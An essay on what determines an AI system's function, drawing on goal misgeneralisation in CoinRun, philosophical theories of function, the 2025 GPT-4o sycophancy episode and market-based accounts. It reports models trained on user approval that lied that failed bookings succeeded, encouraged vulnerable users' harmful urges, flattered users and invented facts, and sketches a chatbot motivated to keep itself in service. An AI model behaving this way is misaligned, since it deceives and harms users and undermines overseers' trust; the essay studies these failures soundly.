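Suppose two developers start with the same weights and the same random numbers. One rewards the system for touching a coin and the other rewards it for reaching the end of a level, but in training every coin lies at the end of its level. The two reward functions give the same value at every step of training, so the first update is the same for both. The updated systems then behave identically in the next batch of levels, which makes the second update the same, and so on until the developers finish with identical weights. The reward functions would still differ on a level with the coin in the middle, where one rewards stopping at the coin and the other rewards running past it to the end.

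In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) distinguish the true goal, which the designer intends, from a proxy goal, which usually calls for the same behaviour in training. They trace goal misgeneralization to non-distinguishing training levels, where every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Adding more of these levels never gives a signal against pursuing the proxy.

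### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to show experimentally that systems do learn the wrong goal in this way. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. They trained a neural network to play from the pixels of the screen, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

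The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation rather than a failure of capability, since an agent that had lost its abilities would have died or got stuck. The agent missed the coin a little less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

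An agent that had learned to "go to the end" might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The training method also used a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides changes to the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. So one training run on one reward had produced a component that moved right and another that gave the highest value to being at the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

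Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and higher percentages improved it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment but scattered the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where no coin had appeared during training.

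Extra reward information may not be the only way to favour the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that was trained on the usual levels and then continued learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had been moved. It learned to collect the moved coins. The rewards it had received earlier fitted both objectives equally well, so something else about the method or the new levels must have favoured the coin.

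### How little a wrong objective can cost

An invented example shows why a training program might tolerate an end-seeking agent even when some coins are elsewhere. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point, 2% of training levels have a moved coin, and the agent misses it in 60% of those. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses

0.02 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.012 points per episode

With a reward of 1, learning to pursue coins adds 0.012 points per episode in training (or 0.12 with CoinRun's actual reward of 10). If the agent also dies in 5% of levels, learning to avoid the enemies adds about four times as much. But if the agent hasn't learned to pursue coins and the developer releases it into a world where every coin has moved, it loses 0.60 points per episode, fifty times as much as in training.

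Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the total reward for an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If no more than a fraction ε of levels distinguish the two goals, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.02 is enough to allow this.

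The theorem shows only that training could stop at such a policy, and in CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels was enough to change the outcome a great deal. One likely reason is that going for the coin doesn't reduce the reward in ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end anyway, so training on those levels doesn't undo what the policy learns from the unusual ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a training method that searches for the revealing levels. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns on a level and what the best policy would earn there. If the agent seeks the end of the level, an opponent that picks levels to maximise regret will choose ones where the agent always misses the coin, so its regret is the full point. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible under this training is also within ε of the best on any mixture of the same levels.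 In their experiments with small mazes, existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than ordinary training, though they did not always find such policies. To use the method, a developer must be able to create the unusual levels and needs a reward that is correct on them.

### Objectives with several features

A training goal can usually be described in more than two ways. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue colour more than shape, although training had rewarded both together.

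Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Each agent afterwards faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that it had never seen, in 100 mazes per pair. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that

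probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

When two objects' scores differ by 1, the agent chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Training didn't require the agents' choices to fit this pattern, but scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the gem. Which feature an agent learns to pursue when the goal is ambiguous therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the pictures. It also depends on the order of training. Agents still preferred features of their first object after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded those features. When the two objects shared a feature, agents developed a much weaker preference for the second object's other feature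 than they would have otherwise.

Suppose an agent trains first on red crosses and then on black rings, and still goes for red things. On the recent-history version of the selected-effects theory, pursuing red is no longer its function, because selection once favoured it but no longer maintains it. The same is true of flight in penguins. But penguins can no longer fly, whereas this agent still pursues red, so its behaviour alone would not reveal that pursuing red had stopped being its function.

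### The signal and the mechanism

Neander's and Millikan's views of the frog suggest two readings of the claim that training selected a system *for* something. On the signal reading, the system's function is determined by what the training signal responded to. The game rewarded the agent for getting coins, so the agent is supposed to get coins, and it malfunctions when it runs past one. On the mechanism reading, the function is determined by what the learned mechanism responds to. Training strengthened a mechanism that moves the agent to the right, so the agent is working properly when it runs past a coin to the end of the level.

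| Case | What success depended on | What the mechanism responds to | Where they come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Food | Small, dark, moving things | A lead pellet |
| Kimu | A place without snorf | Red | A red flag among the snorf |
| CoinRun agent | The coin | The way to the right | A coin in the middle of the level |
| Hospital's tool | Urgency, as nurses judged it | Messages from intensive care | An urgent message from a ward |

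Neander's argument about the frog's eye supports the mechanism reading. If the agent never had more than a slight sensitivity to coins, training can't have strengthened it because of that sensitivity. The reading also gives a plausible account of damage. If a disk error scrambled the agent's weights and it now wandered about at the start of the level, it would be failing by the reading's standard.

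However, the mechanism reading makes it nearly impossible for a system to have learned the wrong objective, because the system is supposed to respond however its trained mechanism responds. A theory of function should at least allow for the possibility that training went wrong. The CoinRun agent raises another problem, since its critic and the component that chose its moves learned to respond to different things. On this reading the two components have different functions, and it is unclear which would be the function of the whole agent.

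The signal reading handles the critic better. *Teleosemantics!*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that a symbol is about whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map of Paris is about Paris because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the city. Training changed the critic's estimates to fit the reward to come. A high estimate beside a wall with no coin is therefore a false estimate of reward, whereas on the mechanism reading it might be a correct report of a wall.

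The two readings could also apply to different things, one to a mechanism within the agent and the other to the agent as a whole. Moving right was the agent's way of getting the coin, just as snapping at dark specks is the frog's way of getting food. When the coin is elsewhere, the mechanism that moves the agent right still performs its function, but the agent as a whole does not. This seems the best description of the CoinRun case. It keeps Neander's point about what the mechanism can detect, but we still need the signal reading to determine what the whole agent is for.

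### Whether the developer's intention has to decide

An intentionalist will say that the signal reading seems right only because everyone knows what the researchers wanted. The researchers wrote the reward for coins, but an observer who knew nothing about them would have no reason to prefer "get the coin" to "reach the end", since two developers with different rewards can end up with identical weights.

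The selected-effects theorist can reply that the two training programs differ in what they would have reinforced under other conditions. If the coins had been elsewhere, the program that rewarded collecting coins would have reinforced going to them, but the program that rewarded reaching the end would not have. This is true whatever the developers intended, and the levels with moved coins confirm it. Moving the coins is like repainting the balls in Sober's toy, which changes one property and keeps the other fixed to show which one makes the difference.

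Suppose a developer wants an agent that finishes levels, and rewards it for collecting coins only because they conveniently mark the finish. After release, the agent runs past a coin that has been moved and finishes the level. An intentionalist would say the agent is working properly. On the signal reading, it is malfunctioning, because the reward program would have favoured the coin. The signal reading therefore does not depend on the developer's intention, although many people would side with the developer here.

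In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned the idea of changing conditions into a formal test. They count a system as an agent when it would have adopted a different policy if its actions had had different effects. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

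Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but because of ice it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, and the mouse learns of this and switches to the left, then its choice depends on where the cheese is.

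The test can also separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means. The cheese is the end because the mouse would still adapt to changes in what gives it cheese, as long as its choice affected whether it got any.

A trained policy generally fails this test, while the process that trained it passes. Once its weights are fixed, the CoinRun agent will keep running right however often the coin moves, but training with moved coins produces a different agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much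 of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. This is close to a selected-effects theorist's view of function.

Applied to CoinRun, the test shows that the end of the level was a means to the coin. The coin was in turn a means to the reward, because training would not have adapted to the coin's position either if the coin had given no reward. If one counts the researchers as part of the process, as Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat's designers, the reward was also a means, because the researchers would have changed it if it had encouraged something they didn't want. Which goal counts as final therefore depends on how much of the process one includes, and including the researchers makes their intentions relevant again.

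A selected-effects theorist needs a reason to treat touching the coin, rather than one of its later effects, as the agent's function. One reason is that touching the coin is the agent's last effect in the game, and everything after that happens in the training program. Similarly, a heart is for pumping blood rather than for leaving descendants. This boundary works for a video game, but it would be harder to draw for a system that can act on the program that scores it, as happens in some reward hacking.

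The hospital's archive also raises the question of the boundary. The archive is a fixed file, so on the narrowest view training responded only to marks that already existed. We can't say what would have happened with an urgent message from a ward unless we include the nurses who made the marks. If they read each message, they would have marked this one urgent, and the tool is supposed to flag it. If they marked everything from intensive care as urgent without reading it, the signal never responded to urgency. Both ways of working could have produced the same file and so the same weights. The developer's intention doesn't distinguish them, but an investigator could ask the nurses which they used.

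*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the formal test because its result depends on how someone draws the causal model. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the model includes extra variables for how the mouse decides and where the cheese tends to be, and finds none if it omits them, though both models describe essentially the same situation. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, while agency seems to come in degrees. These are good reasons not to use the algorithm to decide what counts as an agent. They weaken the reply about training less, because whether training with the coins moved would have produced a different agent doesn't depend on how anyone draws the model.

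### What behaviour reveals about an objective

Applying the mechanism reading, or checking whether a system meets the standard of the signal reading, requires working out what the system pursues. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a behavioural test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow if she would stop watering them once they were certain to grow anyway. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the ordinary CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

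One of their own cases shows that the test can mislead. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Presumably the added sentence only made it more obvious what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him.

There are also formal limits on recovering a reward function from behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues take over a distinction between two of them from Amin and Singh. One kind of ambiguity arises because different reward functions can rank all behaviour in the same way. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Nor does adding a term that cancels out over an episode:

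R′ = R + (value of the next situation) − (value of the present situation)

Here "value" can be any number assigned to a situation, as long as it is zero at the start and after the episode ends. For example, R′ might add a point to the CoinRun agent's reward for each step to the right, subtract a point for each step to the left, and subtract the net total of these points when the level ends. Without discounting, every completed route then has the same total reward under R′ as under R. Joar Skalse and others have since classified such ambiguities for different kinds of behavioural data.

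This ambiguity is mostly harmless for a theory of function, because the rewards that can't be told apart make the same behaviour optimal in every situation. Amin and Singh call the other kind experimental unidentifiability. It arises when two rewards make the same behaviour optimal in every observed situation but different behaviour optimal elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation can result if the situations that separate them occur only after training.

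Langosco and colleagues express the inference from behaviour to objectives with Bayes' rule. For two candidate objectives, it says:

new odds of end-seeking against coin-seeking = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if end-seeking ÷ probability if coin-seeking)

On ordinary levels, an end-seeking agent and a coin-seeking agent are equally likely to behave as observed, so even after a million levels the odds between them depend entirely on what the observer assumed to begin with. A single level with a moved coin can change those odds. If an end-seeking agent would run past the coin 90% of the time and a coin-seeking agent 5% of the time, seeing the agent run past it multiplies the odds that it is end-seeking by 18.

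### Reward, motives and what gets selected

In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the view that a system trained by reinforcement learning is after reward, which the causal test might suggest because it leads past the coin to the reward. The training program uses reward, a number, to change the weights, and a system can become very good at getting reward without having any aim that involves it. The CoinRun agent receives pixels as its input, while the reward goes to the training program. The agent moved right because moving right had preceded rewards, and it kept moving right through the wall, where there was no reward. In Turner's view, reward builds habits of thought into a system, each suited to certain contexts.

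Turner's argument shows that a system need not want reward, but a more capable system that knows about its training might come to want it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares these possibilities. It argues that we should expect AI systems to have the patterns of thought, including motives, that lead to behaviour which causes those same patterns to be selected. This principle does not favour one motive over all others, because a system that pursues reward, one with a collection of chiselled habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that training strongly favours.

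Three customer-service chatbots could all give accurate answers in training for different reasons. One wants its users to have the right information, another wants high ratings, and the third wants to stay in service for reasons of its own and knows that accurate answers will keep it there. Their outputs are the same, so the training signal is the same for all three. Which one training produces then depends on how easily each motive can be reached from the initial weights and how much reasoning it needs to arrive at the right answer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* observes that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that several similar motives share these advantages.

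*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that systems with very similar or identical behaviour in training can produce radically different outcomes after release, depending on their motives. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when the system reflects on them. Such changes matter to a selected-effects theorist because training may never have strengthened or weakened the results of that reflection.

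On the mechanism reading, the three chatbots would have three different functions, and the one whose objective is high ratings would be working properly when it flattered a user to get them. On the signal reading, all three have the function of giving accurate answers, if the signal would have penalised inaccurate ones. A false answer from any of them is then a malfunction, whatever objective produced it.

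## Users and markets as the source of function

If training alone fixes what a chatbot is for, its customers matter only when their reactions reach the training program. The third candidate answer starts with the customers instead, or more broadly with the people who accept what the system does. It can mean any of three claims:

- *Current use*: a thing's function is what its present users do with it.
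- *Market success*: a thing's function is whatever led earlier things of its kind to succeed with buyers.
- *Reflective endorsement*: a thing's function is what the people it affects would accept it for if they thought the matter through.

The claims can imply different functions for the hospital's message tool. If current use fixes the function, the tool gained a new function when the general ward began to rely on it, and it failed at that function on the night of the missed message. If market success fixes the function, the tool was still for sorting intensive-care messages, because its only customers had kept it for that purpose. If reflective endorsement fixes the function, the patient's judgment also matters, even though he neither bought nor used the tool, and he would be unlikely to accept one that ignored messages about him.

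### What people do with a thing

Eaton calls the current-use claim conventionalism. It bases function on public practice, which an observer can study without knowing what the maker intended, but it makes functions hard to distinguish from accidents. A steel belt buckle might stop a bullet, but nobody would conclude that buckles are for stopping bullets. Counting only regular uses excludes this case, but it still makes closing bags a function of the clothes pegs in a household that uses them on every open bag.

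The conventionalist can appeal to pegs in general, most of which do hold washing. Eaton replies that the same problem arises for whole kinds of things, since they too can have common uses that aren't their functions, as paper clips do. Defining a thing's function as what it can do under normal conditions doesn't help either. A car bumper absorbs an impact only in a collision, so "normal" can't mean "usual". If it means "appropriate", we need to know already which uses are appropriate.

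A more promising version bases function on what users are trying to do. This makes failure possible, because a user may not get what she wanted. But it also implies that a chatbot fails when it can't give someone next week's lottery numbers, or when it refuses to write a fake reference for a fraudster. So something other than current users has to determine which of their purposes count.

### Buyers as selectors

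The philosophers Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson gave the market claim an exact form in a 2008 book on functional beauty. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* quotes their definition. Things of a kind have the function F if and only if

(a) they exist now because, in the recent past, their ancestors met some need or want in the marketplace,

(b) the ancestors met it by doing F, and

(c) this success led people to make and distribute more of them.

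Parsons and Carlson's theory is a selected-effects theory in which buyers do the selecting instead of predators and climate. Similar earlier products take the place of ancestors, and manufacture, distribution or preservation takes the place of reproduction. Because the theory considers only the recent past, it allows functions to change, as the same restriction does for penguins' flippers. Eaton, who holds a similar theory, notes that after digital music arrived in the 1980s, the main buyers of record players became audiophiles and disc jockeys. Disc jockeys want a turntable that lets them push a record back and forth by hand, and manufacturers now keep making the design partly for them.

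The theory doesn't require long production runs. *Fact and Function in Architectural Criticism* applies it to buildings, arguing that they get their functions from selection in the marketplace and not from architects' intentions. It tests the theory on Daniel Libeskind's addition to the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto. A building like that can have ancestors only as a member of some kind, such as museums. A new language model is in the same position, but it belongs to several kinds at once. It is a chatbot, a programming tool and the successor to last year's model, and each kind has had customers with their own reasons for buying.

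The market claim is a selection theory, so it is also hard to determine what the market selected *for*. Buyers choose a whole product, so if a chatbot that is fast, accurate and flattering sells well, we can't tell from the sales figures which of these qualities made it sell. Live comparison tests can help if the versions differ in only one respect.

Because the definition requires that a want be met, it faces the problem of phantom functions again. A fuel additive can sell for years without improving anyone's engine. On this definition, as with the amulet, its function must then be something else, such as reassuring drivers. A theorist who looks hard enough can find a satisfied want behind almost any sale, including wants that buyers of some AI products would be embarrassed to have.

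### A coin machine in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explored how function depends on use with a soft-drink machine he called a two-bitser, after the American slang for a quarter. Its makers built it to accept US quarters. A quarter normally puts the machine into an internal state that Dennett called Q. A slug of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q, which is a mistake. The same is true of a Panamanian quarter-balboa, which the machine can't distinguish from a quarter.

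If someone ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, nothing inside it changes, and the same coins put it into state Q as before. But the quarter-balboa is now the right coin, and the US quarter counts as a slug. Dennett thought there was no further fact hidden in the machine about which coin state Q really detects.

If the makers' intention fixed the function, the machine would still be making a mistake every time it accepted a balboa in Panama, which is hard to believe. If current use fixes it, accepting balboas is the machine's function from the first sale, which is more sensible. The market definition gives the same result only later, because the first two-bitser in Panama has no ancestors that succeeded there. Once a bottling company has ordered fifty more because the first one took balboas reliably, accepting balboas is their function. It seems odd that the owner of the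 first machine should have to wait for that order before he can complain about slugs. If he tried several machines and chose this one because it took balboas, he has already done some selecting, though nobody has yet made another.

A developer might train a small model to flag insults on a gaming forum and publish its weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A school could then download it and, without changing the weights, use it to find messages that show a pupil is being bullied. Flagging "You play like a donkey" is correct on the forum, but it is a false alarm when the message is between two friends at the school. The model doesn't flag "nobody would notice if you stayed home tomorrow", since the message contains no insult, and this omission is correct on the forum but a serious miss at the school.

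Unlike the two-bitser, the model is worse at its new job than at its old one. A shopkeeper who moved a two-bitser to a country whose coins it rejected would have bought the wrong machine, and he couldn't reasonably call it broken. The school may likewise have picked the wrong model. It has a better case for saying that the model malfunctions if it first compared several models on its own messages and kept this one because it caught the most bullying, since the model had then shown some ability at the job. The school's choice doesn't affect the function of the forum's copy. The function here therefore belongs to each copy in the setting where it is used, and the published weights may have a different function for each owner.

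### What GPT-4o was for

Between May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o, and the spring of 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the model, which was for a long time the standard one in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such updates worked. In reinforcement learning, the company scored the model's answers with a mixture of reward signals, which reflected whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. It then tested the candidate on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users. It looked at those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model.

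The update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before release, the new version generally did well on the question sets, and users in the live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's tests measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

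The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It called the release the wrong decision and said that in future it would hold back a model over bad behaviour even if live tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from the same week, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

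In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

On the current-use claim, GPT-4o had many functions, including some that OpenAI had not emphasised. The company wrote after the April episode that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Chatterji and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations later in 2025 and found that most messages were unrelated to work, but only a small share concerned relationships or personal reflection. The April version arguably served users who wanted agreement and failed those who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan. The current-use claim provides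 no way to combine these results into an overall judgement of the model.

The market claim has the more uncomfortable implication that agreeing with users was the April version's function, to the extent that this was why OpenAI distributed it. OpenAI did so partly because the users who tried it liked it, and they may have liked it partly because it agreed with them. The live test doesn't show why they liked it, since the update changed several things at once and people may have liked its memory or its fresher information. GPT-4o's return in August is better evidence of what buyers wanted, because OpenAI preserved a specific model after customers had objected to losing it, and preservation counts toward function on Parsons and Carlson's account. For the subscribers who came back for its manner, being good company had become part of GPT-4o's function, whatever OpenAI had planned.

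It's harder to say what people would have endorsed on reflection. Few of the users who gave a thumbs-up to praise for a bad idea would have wanted a model that praised bad ideas if someone had described it that way. But many of the people who protested in August had heard the criticism of GPT-4o's flattery and still wanted the model. Perhaps they endorsed its warmth but not its readiness to agree. On reflection, users might also consider people who never used ChatGPT, such as the colleague of a user whom the April version had made angrier.

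### Training a model on approval

OpenAI's update mixed user ratings with other signals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when ratings are the only signal. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf, and training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of situation:

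| Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks |
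| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds despite the model's earlier safety training, and they also appeared in larger models from another developer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users were unrealistic in places, especially in the assumption that anyone who tried the harmful thing would enjoy it. They therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users set to reward bad advice, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

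Adding examples from safety training did little to prevent this, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but it had a side effect in the booking setting. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

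No real person took part in these experiments, so they don't show how often actual users reward bad advice. They do show that a high approval rating is compatible with serious harm to a small group. The user who was told that her ticket was booked gave a good rating, though she didn't have the ticket she wanted. Under the market definition, the lie has no function if "met a need" is read strictly, but if reassurance counts as a need, the lie's function was to reassure her.

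El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to a market by making models compete. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the version the majority chose. In one variant, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought.

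They then matched each trained model against its untrained self on new products, candidates and articles. Without any improvement, it would win 50% of the time. GPT-4o judged how many of the messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and problem | Model | Wins after training | Problem before | Problem after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
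| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The trained models invented details. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post about a bombing raised the number of dead from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and the harmful content they looked for increased in nine cases out of ten. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and the great majority of pitches stayed honest. When real people compared pitches by the trained and untrained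 Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in sales wasn't limited to simulated buyers.

It's less clear that buyers selected the models *for* dishonesty. El and Zou found that harmful content generally rose along with success, but Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful while winning hardly any more often. With the simpler training method, their misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while their share of wins rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's false claims may have come along with a livelier style, just as Sober's toy selects green balls only because they are small. If so, the falsehoods wouldn't be part of the model's function even on the market claim. To test this, researchers would have to show buyers pairs of equally lively pitches, one true and one false.

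### Manipulation, disagreement and outsiders

A standard is of little use if a system can meet it by winning approval by any means available. A defender of the market claim can reply that functions needn't be moral. If flattery sold the chatbot, then flattery is one of its functions, and we can condemn it on other grounds. That is consistent, but a developer who calls flattery a fault then can't appeal to the market and needs a standard by which an answer can be wrong even if it wins approval.

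Reflective endorsement seems to offer one, because it depends on whether a user would still approve if she knew how the system had won her approval. The user with no ticket clearly wouldn't. Other cases are harder because using a system changes people. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may endorse it sincerely and with full information, though he would have found the idea dismal before he began. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), points out that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings without becoming better informed. Nobody has a settled account of which changes are legitimate. Rejecting them all would be too strict, since people's needs have always changed along with their tools. Eaton notes that cooks came to prepare food that suits the fork, which nobody considers manipulation.

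This problem arises in practice when developers collect ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the usual training data as a static snapshot of annotators' preferences, which the released model keeps following while its users and their world change. Developers could update the snapshot by collecting new ratings later, but by then the model might have influenced how people rate.

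Users also disagree. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that formal models of systems serving many people show that no single objective can satisfy all of them at once. Any way of combining their wishes therefore favours somebody. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the usual method of training on many people's ratings amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose ten raters compare three replies to a request for a joke. Seven enjoy a joke with an ethnic slur most, then a harmless joke, then a refusal. The other three belong to the group in question and prefer the harmless joke, then the refusal, then the slur. The points are:

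- joke with a slur: 7 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 14
- harmless joke: 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13
- refusal: 7 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3

The slur wins by a point, although every rater would have been fairly content with the harmless joke. A market similarly favours majorities, and it also gives more weight to people who spend more. Personalised models would reduce the conflict, but the model that found the vulnerable 2% was also tailoring its behaviour to each user.

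AI systems also affect people who neither buy nor use them. A voter who believes a false campaign statement didn't buy the model that wrote it, and the hospital's patients have no vote on renewing the licence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might honestly say they would enjoy it, but the people who own the stories would have reason to object. If current use or market success determines the model's function, their objection counts only if they happen to be customers or can sue.

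### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to these problems by treating ratings as evidence about a standard that exists apart from anyone's preferences. Annotators who compare two answers are usually judging how well each one follows the instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. A judge at a dog show can similarly prefer a spaniel she wouldn't want at home. On their view, the standard belongs to a role, and a system that serves one person should meet the criteria for performing its role well. For a general-purpose model, that role is being an assistant.

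In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending that one option is clearly best. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help harm others. By this standard, a flattering answer from the April version of GPT-4o was bad even if the user gave it a thumbs-up, just as a secretary who hides a cancelled flight does her job badly even if her employer is pleased that afternoon.

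When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those with a stake in it to negotiate the standards for its role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and assistants need rules of their own. The parties will never agree on how to rank every possible outcome, but they only need to agree on some requirements that each can accept. Owners of copyrighted stories would take part, and might get a veto over copying. If a system hardly affects anyone but its user, there is less need to agree, and people can run separate systems for different purposes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes that the documents governing a model should justify the standards for its social role through fair deliberation among stakeholders.

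The proposal handles manipulation better than a market does, because a system can't change the standard for its role by charming one user. It also includes outsiders in the agreement. But it relies on that agreement being fair, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what makes it so. One test that might be enough is that everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. They lean towards a more demanding test, that the standards be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. A company whose chatbot sells because it is affectionate could pass the first test and fail the second.

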